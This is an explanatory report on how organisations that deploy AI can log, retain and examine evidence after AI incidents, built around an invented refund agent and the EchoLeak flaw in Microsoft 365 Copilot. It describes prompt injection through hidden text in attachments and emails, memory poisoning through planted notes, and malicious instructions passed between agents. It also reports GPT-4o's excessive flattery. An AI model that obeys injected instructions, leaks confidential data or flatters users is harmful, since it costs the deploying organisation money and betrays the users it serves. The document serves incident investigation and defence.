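# Preserving evidence and reporting AI incidents inside organisations that deploy AI

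## AI incidents in organisations that use AI systems

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Many incidents happen inside organisations that did not build the system. A hospital's triage software may rank a patient too low, or a benefits office's chatbot may give claimants the wrong deadline. To find out what happened, the organisation needs records, many of which are lost in the ordinary course of business, and staff who speak up when something looks wrong. Aviation, medicine and computer security have worked for decades on preserving evidence and getting staff to report problems. This work is newer in AI, and Matias and Zhang (2026) claim in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that no standards for AI incidents exist.

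*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for something other than private purposes. So the hospital is a deployer, and the firm that sold it the triage software is a provider. Often a third company trained the underlying model and rents out access to it over the internet (a "hosted" model).

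A company that builds its own tool around a hosted model may legally be both the tool's provider and its deployer. This makes little practical difference to evidence, because in either role the company controls the scaffolding (the ordinary software that assembles the model's inputs and connects the model to other systems) but not the model.

### Incidents, near misses and serious incidents

The definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a survey of more than thirty frameworks, standards and laws. They recognise four kinds of harm:

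- injury to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Perset and Aranda count financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property, so a company that loses money through its own chatbot has had an AI incident even if no customer was harmed. Misuse also counts, whether or not it was intentional.

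A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD includes near misses in a broader category, "AI hazard", which also covers standing conditions that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as an agent with far more access than its task requires. Unlike a standing condition, a near miss happens at a particular time and can leave much the same traces as an incident, so an organisation can learn from it without harm having occurred.

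The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event that leads to certain listed harms, such as death or serious damage to property. The OECD has a similar category, but Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious. They also point out that small incidents can add up to a serious one, so an organisation that judges each complaint separately may not notice when the complaints together amount to a serious incident.

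### An invented case: the refund agent

In this invented case, a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as browsers, databases or payment systems. This one runs on a hosted model, handles 40,000 conversations a day, reads customers' messages and attachments, and can pay out money. Some customers send attachments containing hidden text, which the model treats as instructions, so the agent pays 212 refunds that it should have refused. It pays the first on day 1, and a clerk notices the problem on day 47.

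This is an AI incident under the OECD definition, because lost money counts as harm to property, but it is probably not a serious incident under the AI Act. Any hidden instruction that the agent read but did not follow was a near miss.

Discovery took so long because the bad refunds were rare. By day 47 the agent had handled about 1.9 million conversations, and roughly one in 9,000 involved a bad refund. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations every day would have had only about a 40% chance of seeing one of them by then, and might well have noticed nothing odd in it, because the text was hidden.

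Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, discuss a real example called EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public notices outlined what happened, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from genuine requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the logs, the model's reasoning traces (the text it writes while working towards an answer) and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

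### Why AI failures are harder to reconstruct

When ordinary software fails, an engineer can usually reproduce the failure by running the same version with the same input. This does not always work, for example when a fault appears only under heavy load. It works less often with AI systems, for several reasons.

An AI agent can respond to the same input in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an airline's refund agent that approves a request on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two, under the same policy. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents answering test questions produced between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that all four models it covered behaved inconsistently on identical inputs.

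In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) forensically examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They ran it on a test machine and compared the disk before and after each action. When asked to set a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited an existing text file. Gruber and Hilgert could not get identical runs even after fixing every variable under their control. The causes of this variation range from random sampling inside the model to replies from outside services.

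This weakens the evidence from replay, which is running the same system again on recorded inputs to see whether the failure recurs. If the retailer replays a conversation from day 1 and the agent refuses the refund, the attachment may still have caused the original payment. If the agent pays, the retailer has learned that the attachment can trigger a payment, but not that it did so on day 1. However, Gruber and Hilgert found that configuration files, stored credentials and directory layouts came out the same each time, so investigators can treat much of the evidence as they would in any other computer investigation.

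The model may also have changed since the failure. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that a company using conventional software chooses when to adopt a new version of a component and tests it first, whereas a hosted model can change while its address and name stay the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. They also examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All offered dated or numbered versions, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety documents. They looked only at public information, so a large customer's contract may promise more.

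Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes at 189 hosted endpoints (addresses at which a model answers). Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint a one-letter message and tracked the probabilities returned with the first fragment of the reply. They identified 37 likely changes, at 29 of the endpoints. Their test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or serving software, and it works only where the host reveals those probabilities. Fireworks had the highest rate of any host, at 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. If the retailer's model changed at that rate, the chance of at least one change between day 1 and day 47 would be about one in four.

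For each request, the scaffolding assembles the language model's input from standing instructions, passages fetched from a policy database, the conversation so far, and whatever it extracted from the attachments. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) rank AI evidence by how quickly it disappears and place this input second, after the chips' working memory. Unless the deployer logs it, the input usually disappears when the request ends. The retailer may well still have the customer's attachment, but the file alone does not establish which parts of it reached the model or what other instructions accompanied them. Gruber and Hilgert found a similar gap in OpenClaw, whose logs do not explicitly record which tools the agent had available at a given moment.

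Even the evidence that survives is rarely in one place. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial adviser's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The advisory firm has the prompts, the logs and the documents that the assistant consulted, and can show that a suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The cause is in the training data, which only the model's provider can inspect. A regulator has little more than the assistant's outputs, and by the time it gets involved, the provider has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the party that suffers the harm first often has the least access to the evidence that would explain it. The retailer is better placed than the advisory firm, since the hidden text came in through its own customer service channel, but it would probably need the model's supplier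 to find out why the model followed the text.

Finally, an AI system's output often causes harm only after a person acts on it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes code exposing private data, which a human then approves and deploys. A log may show that a nurse clicked "accept" on a triage score, but not whether the nurse read the score, trusted it or was rushing to clear many others, so somebody has to ask. The answers may conflict, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that there may be no single true account of such an event. In the refund case, the human decision came earlier, when someone at the retailer gave the agent authority to pay.

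### What an investigation is for

The evidence needed about an AI incident depends on what it will be used for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the policy goal first among seven features that distinguish reporting systems, yet Pustozerova and colleagues find that the precise goal of AI incident reporting remains undefined. Inside an organisation that deploys AI, four purposes tend to come up.

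Repair requires the least evidence. The retailer's engineers need a few attachments that trigger a payment, the current configuration, and a test of whether a fix works. They do not have to prove where the attachments came from, and a rough diagnosis is enough if the payments stop. Repair is also the purpose most likely to interfere with the others, because a hurried fix can overwrite the settings that an investigator would want to see.

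Learning from the incident takes more information, much of it not technical. To understand why an attachment could influence a payment at all and why 47 days passed, the retailer needs cases that went well alongside the 212 that did not, including hidden instructions that failed and odd refunds that staff saw and let through. Ezell and colleagues treat an agent incident as a chain of causes that runs from the system's design and training, through the conditions it met in use, to the visible error. Fixing only the visible error leaves the earlier causes in place. Frank accounts from staff matter most at this stage.

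Liability determines whether the customers who planted the text, a supplier or the retailer bears the loss. An opponent will challenge the evidence, so a few good examples are not enough. The retailer would have to link each disputed payment to an account, an attachment and a time, and show that nobody had altered the records since. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish forensics from debugging on this basis, because forensic findings must withstand challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. This requires documented custody and, as far as possible, results that someone else can reproduce.

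An organisation with a regulatory duty to report must answer narrower questions, often sooner: whether the event meets the legal threshold, who was affected, and when the organisation found out. It may not have a complete explanation by the deadline. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect that filings will typically rest on a partial reconstruction from the deployer's side, and they recommend stating how confident the organisation is in each finding.

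These purposes can conflict. An employee who would talk freely to a colleague improving the system may say very little to a lawyer. Complete logs also contain customers' personal data, which is why Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted extracts in the incident report and keeping the full version for investigators who ask. On day 47 the retailer cannot know which purpose will matter most. At least where a substantial sum or anyone's health is involved, it is sensible to preserve evidence to the standard a dispute would require and decide afterwards how much of it to analyse, though this would be wasted effort for trivial faults.

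### Two conditions for learning from an incident

The first condition is that a record exists. The retailer cannot go back on day 47 and log what the model received on day 1. If it logged those inputs but deletes them after 30 days, it has already lost the records from the first two weeks of bad refunds, which were the best evidence of how the scheme began.

The second is that someone reports the incident. The clerk who notices a strange refund could reverse it and tell nobody. The logs would then expire unread, and another customer would probably learn the trick before anyone else at the retailer did. Outsiders are unlikely to make up for the clerk's silence. Matias and Zhang observe that a company that releases a model for others to run on their own machines has trouble seeing incidents at all. The OECD's public tracker draws on news articles and probably captures only a subset of events,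 according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Two hundred improper refunds at one retailer are unlikely to make the news.

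## Which logs and artefacts a reconstruction needs

The records the retailer should have been keeping on day 1 depend on what could have made its agent pay. Ezell and colleagues list the possible causes of an agent incident, then work out which records would confirm or rule out each one. They draw partly on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, an aviation scheme in which investigators trace an accident from the crew's mistake back through supervision to how the airline is run.

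### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same between uses: its training data and feedback, the methods used to train it, its standing instructions (the "system prompt") and its scaffolding. A fault in any of these can cause a class of incidents. In May 2025 a change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A month earlier an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. A deployer can read the instructions and scaffolding it wrote, but it has to ask the provider about training.

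Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use, including the task, the tools and the information available. Ezell and colleagues describe a hypothetical customer support agent that looks up each customer's order history before giving advice. Sometimes it reaches its lookup limit and gives generic advice instead. The agent's design is the same in both cases, so an investigator without a record of the failed lookup would probably look for the cause in the wrong place.

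Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent carried out its task, and they come closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. In their example, a coding assistant adding card payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand subscriptions and so leave out recurring billing, build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available, or omit error handling. The framework uses these terms only to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent has anything like a human mind.

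The bad refunds could involve all three. The scaffolding may have passed the attachment's text to the model without marking it as untrusted (a system factor). A customer planted the text, and the agent could pay without asking anyone (contextual factors). The agent then acted on the text as if it were a legitimate instruction (a cognitive error). Each suggests a different repair, and the supplier would have to make some of them. The categories overlap, since the agent's power to pay is also a design choice. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting each factor in the category that best helps to find a remedy.

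The paper derives its framework from safety engineering and published examples. It does not test whether investigators who hold these records reach better explanations than those who do not, and it acknowledges that the framework omits causes specific to particular fields, such as medicine. The framework works best as a checklist of hypotheses.

### Matching records to questions

Ezell and colleagues name three kinds of information investigators need. The first is the activity log, which should cover every component separately. In the retailer's agent, that means the attachment reader, any filter, the model and the payment tool. If the log holds only the customer's message and the final reply, nobody can tell whether a filter missed the hidden text or never ran.

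The second is system documentation and access: descriptions of the system, its change history, artefacts such as the scaffolding code, and a way to run the system again. The third is information about the tools, much of which never passes through the model. The table lists the main records, the question each helps to answer, and the factors in their framework that each relates to.

| Record | Question it helps to answer | Factors |
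|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | What had the organisation told the model to do? | System |
| User's prompt | What did the person ask for? | Contextual |
| External information, such as attachments, web pages and search results | What else did the model read, and was any of it false or hostile? | Contextual |
| Scaffolding logs | Did a filter, parser or template drop, alter or let through something? | System |
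| Reasoning traces | What assumptions and plans did the model write down? | All three |
| Responses and actions | What did the agent do, and in what order? | All three |
| Timestamps and identifiers | Which entries belong to the same event? | All three |
| Documentation and change logs | What had changed shortly before the failure? | System |
| Artefacts, such as scaffolding code | Did the software work as its documentation describes? | System |
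| Versions, settings and access to the system | Can investigators run the same thing again? | All three, mainly through replay |
| Tool descriptions, versions and permissions | What could the agent have done with each tool? | Contextual |
| Tool state and errors | What did the tool contain at the time, and was it working? | Contextual |

Reasoning traces look like the most worthwhile records in the table because they are relevant to every part of a reconstruction, though it is disputed how far a trace reflects what produced the action.

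Ezell and colleagues suggest recording the state of the agent's tools, which is easy to forget, such as the contents of a shopping cart before, during and after the agent's involvement. In the refund case, this means the status of each order. By day 47 all 212 orders were probably marked "refunded", which hides that the return window had already closed when the agent paid. In another of their examples, an agent operates a web browser and logs screenshots, but these may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Online documentation for a tool also changes, so they recommend linking to an archived copy from the date of the incident.

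The change log is the easiest part of the documentation for a deployer to keep itself. The deployer can record every change to its own instructions, policy database, tools and scaffolding, though not how its supplier retrained the model. If the retailer had switched to a new attachment reader two days before the first bad refund, a dated entry in the log would probably save its engineers a lot of work.

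### What the public does not know about EchoLeak

The public material on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, includes a description by the security company Aim Labs, a Microsoft advisory and an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Ezell and colleagues sorted this material into their three categories and found some information for each, but not enough to complete any of them.

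Under system factors, the scaffolding evidently did not stop the incoming malicious email or the outgoing confidential data. Microsoft has not published the scaffolding's design, so outsiders cannot tell why. A filter may have missed the hidden text in the email, or there may have been no filter at that point. Under contextual factors, the attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read, but the range of emails that would have worked is poorly understood. The cognitive error is also unknown.

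These gaps matter to an organisation that uses Copilot because it has to judge whether the fix is enough. If Microsoft only blocked one particular phrasing that its defences had missed, a reworded email might succeed, but the wording would matter much less if Microsoft closed the route by which data left the system. A customer would probably hold only one of the records needed to judge this, the email, since the prompts that Copilot builds from it are created inside Microsoft's service.

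### What an attacker adds to the list

Much of the evidence in an ordinary malfunction concerns the agent's own behaviour. In an attack, investigators also need to find out where the attacker got in and how far the agent's permissions reached. Pustozerova and colleagues asked what a report on such an incident should contain. Two editors combined contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry, who did not necessarily endorse every part of the result. The recommendations are informed opinion about which records would help, and nobody has yet tested them on a set of real incidents.

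Memory is one of their main additions. Many agents save notes to consult in later conversations. An attacker who plants a false note can influence the agent weeks afterwards, in a conversation that contains nothing suspicious. Suppose the retailer's agent had read a hidden instruction on day 1 and saved a note that certain orders qualify for refunds without a receipt. Later refund requests would have no malicious attachment, and the cause would be very hard to find without a log of what the agent wrote to memory, when it did so, and what it had read beforehand.

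Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording all reads and writes, and where each item of external data came from. If a source is stable and has version numbers, recording the version number is enough. If it has no versions, or if the agent can alter it, they recommend saving the full content.

They also want investigators to be able to follow delegation, the chain of requests from the original person or agent to the action. An agent may act with the permissions of the user it is helping or through its own account. If the retailer's agent has its own account with broad access to orders, a customer may be able to use it to get information they couldn't open directly. That would be a fault in the permissions, even if the model behaved well. The expert list also includes the agent's authentication tokens. Anyone who read a log containing a working token would gain the same access as the agent,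 so it is safer to store a fingerprint or reference number instead.

Autonomy needs two entries, because an agent's freedom in practice can differ from what its design allows. The retailer's design document might require staff to approve any refund above €100. On the day of the incident, somebody might have switched the rule off to clear a backlog, or a supervisor might have approved 300 refunds with one click. An investigator needs to know which approval rule was in force and whether a person applied it.

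Pustozerova and colleagues make the same distinction for tools. They compare agents with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. A list of the tools the agent called shows what happened, and a list of the tools it could have called indicates how much worse the attack might have been.

If several agents work together, the messages between them are also evidence. One agent can pass a malicious instruction to another, and their interaction can cause a failure even when each agent does what its designers expected. The order of events may also be unclear, because components that run in parallel can have inconsistent clocks. Organisations can address this by giving every action an identifier and recording which earlier action triggered it, so that the sequence does not depend on the clocks alone.

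A complete log can still be nearly useless if it describes events at too low a level. For an agent that operates a web page, "clicked at this position on the screen" means little after someone redesigns the page. "Clicked the approve button" is more useful, but it is an interpretation that could be wrong, so it seems best to keep both. Pustozerova and colleagues call the distance between the two a semantic gap and treat it as an unsolved research problem. They also do not settle which of their items should be compulsory, and they warn that extensive logging costs money and collects sensitive information.

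### Systems that score or classify

Many organisations that deploy AI don't use agents. Their software scores a patient, a loan application or a transaction, and a person or a simple rule acts on the score. Such a system has no conversation or reasoning trace, and usually no tools, so most of the records above do not exist. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of international standard 24970 on logging, covers AI systems of every kind. Its examples of possible log contents include input features, output values and a user's decision to override the system. A deployer should also record the threshold, the model version and what the person saw.

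Suppose a hospital's triage software estimates each patient's risk of rapid deterioration and flags anyone who scores 0.30 or more. One patient scores 0.27, waits four hours and collapses.

The hospital first needs the input features, which are the values the model used, such as age, heart rate and oxygen level. It should keep them as the model received them. For example, the software may have silently substituted an average because nobody had entered the heart rate, and a nurse may have added the true figure to the patient's chart an hour later. Anyone who reconstructs the case from the chart will then calculate a higher score than the nurse saw and may wrongly conclude that the software malfunctioned.

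The log should record the score and the threshold in separate fields. An entry that says only "not flagged" could mean a score of 0.29, which suggests a badly placed threshold, or 0.02, which suggests the model misjudged the patient completely. Administrators can often change the threshold without changing the model, so the log should include the value in force that day. If the hospital also stores scores for patients it did not flag, it can work out how many more people a threshold of 0.25 would have flagged, and whether the staff could have coped.

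Investigators can replay a score only if they know the model version and the hospital or its supplier still has it. A conventional scoring model usually produces the same score from the same features, so replay is much stronger evidence here than it is for an agent. If the recalculated score does not match the one in the log, something in the record is wrong or missing.

The remaining fields record what people saw and did. The nurse may have seen the number 0.27, a green light or a position in a long list, either before or after forming an opinion. The hospital can save an image of the screen or, to use less storage, the version of the display and the data in it. It should also record whether the nurse followed the software or overrode it, when, and what reason they gave. Otherwise, investigators can't tell from the records whether the software ranked a patient too low or flagged the patient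 and a nurse moved them down.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues more broadly that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. The argument is plausible for triage, where the software may be involved for a fraction of a second and people for several hours.

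Some faults are visible only across many records. If a laboratory starts to report a blood test in different units, each score may look reasonable while the distribution of scores shifts. The ISO/IEC draft lists unusual inputs, inputs outside the system's intended range and gradual model drift among the events that should trigger logging. To detect drift, the hospital needs the features from ordinary days as well as from days when something went wrong.

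### What Article 12 requires

*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, the logs must help detect risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

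The Article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, typically at a distance, from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result.

For everything else, the Act sets out the purposes of logging but, as the appliedAI Institute notes, gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Pustozerova and colleagues make the same point about tool calls, memory writes and delegation. A system could therefore comply with Article 12 and still lack most of the records an investigator would want after an agent incident.

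Article 12 has two further limits for deployers. It concerns what a system must be capable of, so it falls mainly on providers, and it applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage of patients but probably not refund agents. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the recently postponed start dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until then, a hospital that wants particular fields in its triage logs has to ask for them when it buys the software.

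### What the technical standards add

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* is a draft European standard on logging, written to support Article 12. It interprets traceability as the ability to reconstruct, from automatic logs, enough of how the system was functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a narrower aim than explaining an incident, because on all 212 occasions the retailer's agent may have been running the version its engineers approved and doing the job they gave it.

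The CEN draft is meant for high-risk systems, but its definition of an event is useful well beyond them because it includes an expected change that does not occur. By that definition, a malware scan that fails to start is an event, and a log should record it. Many logs record only what software did, so an investigator has to infer from a missing entry that a safeguard was absent.

The ISO/IEC draft is more general. It makes risk the main criterion for choosing what to log and requires the system's documentation to justify those choices and specify what happens when the log runs out of space. It also requires logs to link related events where this is technically feasible and necessary to manage risk. Its introduction says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that what is relevant changes over time. This is a good reason to review the list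 of logged fields after every incident and near miss.

According to VDE, the draft's clause on required information concentrates on errors: codes, messages, severity, the operation that failed, retries, fallbacks and recovery. It also includes time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers as context. These records would help a great deal with a crash but less with the refund agent. The payment software processed all 212 bad payments without any error, so a retailer that logged only errors would have nothing to examine.

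Neither standard was final in mid-2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. The standards catalogue gives May 2027 as the planned publication date for the CEN standard. The final texts may differ from the drafts, so designing a logging system around their clause numbers would be premature.

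OpenTelemetry, which works at a lower level, is an open-source project that gives software companies common names and formats for the data their programs emit, so that one analysis tool can read records from many systems. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, and a companion document covers agents. (A "span" is the record of one operation, with a start and an end.) The items it names include the model's standing instructions, the text of a search query, the identifier of a tool call and the arguments passed to the tool. An organisation that adopts these names doesn't have to invent its own, and can still read its old logs after changing software vendors.

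These conventions are also unfinished. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) found that they were still marked as in development, with no public date for a stable version. One release had already replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so an investigator who searched for only one of these names would miss every record made under the other. A simple precaution is to store the version of the conventions with each record.

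The conventions also come from people who repair software, and the choice of fields reflects this. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that the fields identify which agent ran and its version, but not who authorised it to act or within what limits. In OpenTelemetry's own example, retrieved documents appear as identifiers with relevance scores. If the retailer edits its refund policy in place, the identifier will then point to the new text. The fields help an investigator only if the organisation also archives the documents they refer to.

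### One tool call, field by field

The table below shows a full record of the agent's call to the payment tool on day 1 of the invented case. All the values are made up. The fields are ranked by how important they are for the retailer to keep, with the most important first.

| | Field | Value | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifiers of the conversation, model request and tool call | conv-71c9, req-3, call-3a | Joins this entry to the attachment, the payment and the other steps |
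| 2 | Times of call and reply | 2 March 2026, 10:42:07.318 and 10:42:08.102 UTC | Establishes the order of events |
| 3 | Tool and arguments | issue_refund; order 88213; €164.00; "damaged on arrival" | States exactly what the agent asked for |
| 4 | Result | Succeeded; payment P-550917 | Separates attempts from losses |
| 5 | Complete input to the model | Stored copy in-9f2e, with the text extracted from receipt.pdf | Establishes whether the hidden text reached the model |
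| 6 | Source of each part of the input | Instructions v31; policy passages 12 and 40, v8; customer's message; customer's upload | Separates the retailer's words from the attacker's |
| 7 | Model and settings | Name requested, name returned by the supplier, temperature 0.2 | Supports replay and comparison with other dates |
| 8 | Scaffolding versions | Refund agent 4.2.1; attachment reader 2.0 | Connects the failure to recent changes |
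| 9 | Identity and authority | Account refund-bot, acting for customer C-20418; limit of €200 without approval | Establishes under whose permission the agent paid |
| 10 | Checks and approvals | Attachment filter did not run (unsupported file type); fraud check passed; no human approval required | Identifies safeguards that failed or were absent |
| 11 | State before the call | Delivered 61 days earlier; return window closed; no earlier refund | Establishes that the refund was improper |
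| 12 | Tools available | lookup_order, search_policy, issue_refund, escalate | Indicates what else the agent could have done |
| 13 | Memory read and written | None | Rules out a planted note |
| 14 | Reasoning trace | 180 words, as returned by the supplier | Suggests why the agent paid |

Even this one record would give the engineers a promising lead. The attachment reader accepted a type of file that the filter could not handle, so the hidden text passed through unchecked. Field 10 would show this only because the software recorded that the check had not run. Fields 8 and 10 together might also show that the mismatch began with version 2.0 of the reader.

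OpenTelemetry has names for several of these fields, including the arguments and the tool call's identifier. Axiom, a company that stores logs, lists more for the agent and the conversation. The retailer would probably have to define its own for the payment limit, the approval and the state of the order, because these depend on how its business works.

### What to give up first

The ranking depends on whether the retailer could later recover the information from another source and whether other records become useless without it.

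Fields 1 to 4 take up a few hundred bytes and link the other records to each other. The payment system has its own entry for the €164, but without a shared identifier, investigators could only guess from times and amounts which conversation it belongs to. For a retailer that handles 40,000 conversations a day, such guesses would often be wrong.

Organisations are most tempted to drop field 5, the complete input, because it is the largest field and contains the most personal data. It ranks high because nothing else can replace it. Once the clerk has found one planted sentence on day 47, an engineer can search every stored input for the same sentence. That search would find other payments that followed it, as well as conversations in which the agent read it and refused to pay. The search would miss a customer who used different words, so it gives a minimum count. Without the inputs, the retailer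 can only look for refunds that seem odd, which is how the scheme escaped notice for so long.

Storing the inputs takes a modest amount of space for a company of the retailer's size. If each conversation involves five calls to the model and each input is 50 kilobytes of text, the retailer produces about 10 gigabytes a day, or just under half a terabyte in 47 days. It can reduce this by storing the standing instructions and policy passages once and referring to them by version. Images and other attachments need more space. Privacy is a more serious constraint than storage, and it affects how long the retailer should keep the inputs and who may read them.

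Fields 7 to 10 take little space but need some engineering because their values come from different systems. The model name the supplier returns may not identify the model exactly, but a change in that name is a useful warning. Field 9 would move towards the top of the list in a dispute over who authorised a payment, and for an agent that can act for several departments.

The last four fields are easier to do without in this case. The retailer may be able to rebuild field 11 from the order system's history, if the system keeps one. It can work out field 12 from the scaffolding version if it has archived the code and the list of tools does not change while the agent is running. Field 13 is empty because this agent has no lasting memory. For an agent with lasting memory, field 13 belongs next to field 5.

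The reasoning trace comes last here, although Ezell and colleagues' framework treats it as relevant to every kind of cause. A trace can give investigators a good first hypothesis within minutes, and a retailer that receives traces and has room to store them should keep them. But some suppliers provide only a summary or nothing, and a trace is weak evidence on its own. If the retailer has the trace but not the input, investigators can read what the model wrote about an attachment but can't check it against the attachment itself.

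An organisation can also keep full records of some events and very little about others. When failures are rare, choosing those events by risk, as the ISO/IEC draft recommends, is better than choosing them at random. A full record of a random 1% of conversations would have captured about two of the 212 bad refunds. The retailer could instead keep all fourteen fields whenever a customer uploads a file or the agent tries to pay, and only the first four for other tool calls. It should apply the rule to attempted payments as well as completed ones, or it will lose the near misses. Any such rule depends on someone guessing in advance what will cause failures, and before day 1 the retailer might not have thought of attachments.

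## How long to keep records, and what the supplier holds

Logs have to be kept for longer than the delay between the first failure and its discovery. If the retailer deletes its logs after 30 days and the clerk notices the bad refunds on day 47, the logs from the first 17 days are gone. If the 212 refunds were spread evenly over the 47 days, about 77 of them have no log.

Deletion also continues after discovery until someone stops it. Suppose the clerk's report takes a week to reach an engineer who can switch off the deletion job. The retailer then loses the logs for days 18 to 24 as well, and the number of refunds without a log rises to about 108. To keep every log from day 1, it would have needed to retain logs for 47 days if deletion stopped immediately, or 54 days with the week's delay.

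### Choosing a period

An organisation can make a reasonable guess at the discovery delay from its own routines. If the retailer compares refunds with orders once a quarter, a bad refund at the start of the quarter can go unnoticed for about 90 days. Past incidents are another guide, but they probably make the delay look too short because they leave out problems that nobody found.

The cause may also be older than the first harm, as when an attacker plants a false note in an agent's memory weeks before the agent acts on it. Investigators also want records of ordinary traffic from before the trouble began, for comparison. Pustozerova and colleagues say that how much activity an organisation has to log before and after an incident is an open research question. As a rough guess, the retailer might allow 90 days to discover the incident, 14 to stop deletion and 30 for comparison, or about four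 and a half months in total.

### Storage and tiers

Storing all five model inputs from each of the retailer's conversations takes about 10 GB a day. Much of this is repetition, because each input usually contains the conversation so far. If the retailer stores only the last and longest input, at 50 kB, it needs 2 GB a day for 40,000 conversations, or 366 GB over 183 days. (This works only if the scaffolding never drops earlier text from later inputs.)

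Screenshots need far more storage than text. If the agent worked through a web browser and saved one 5 MB screenshot per conversation, the screenshots alone would take up 200 GB a day, or about 36.6 TB over 183 days. At an assumed price of €0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing six months of text would cost about €7 a month, while storing six months of screenshots would cost about €730 a month. Keeping either quickly searchable would cost more.

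A single retention period for everything is therefore a poor choice. The organisation either pays to keep bulky records it will rarely need, or deletes small, valuable ones early and saves little space. The table shows example retention tiers for the retailer, assuming that the agent tries to pay in one conversation out of twenty.

| Records | Kept for | Approximate volume |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, times, tool calls and results | 2 years | 0.07 TB |
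| Text of the model's inputs | 183 days | 0.37 TB |
| Screenshots from conversations in which the agent tried to pay | 183 days | 1.8 TB |
| All other screenshots | 30 days | 5.7 TB |

The total is about 8 TB, compared with 37 TB for keeping all the text and screenshots for six months. On day 47 the retailer would still have the full record of all 212 bad refunds. It would have lost older screenshots of conversations in which the agent read a hidden instruction and ignored it, but would still have the text.

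Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest that organisations keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. They also suggest setting a longer period from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as with agents that help users make financial decisions or can buy things through users' accounts.

### The six-month minimum in the AI Act

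Paragraph 6 of *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law keep the logs as part of the documentation that law already requires. Providers have a matching duty with the same six-month minimum, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces. The deployer's duty starts to apply on the same postponed dates as Article 12, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

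Six months would have been ample for the refund agent, but it may be too short for failures that develop slowly. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the minimum period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up in small steps. If an attacker adds one misleading note a week to an agent's memory from January and the effects become obvious in September, the logs of the first notes may already be gone. A hospital has a different reason to keep records longer, since a patient may complain or sue years after a wrong triage score. The Act allows for this because it requires the period to suit the system's purpose and sets six months as the minimum.

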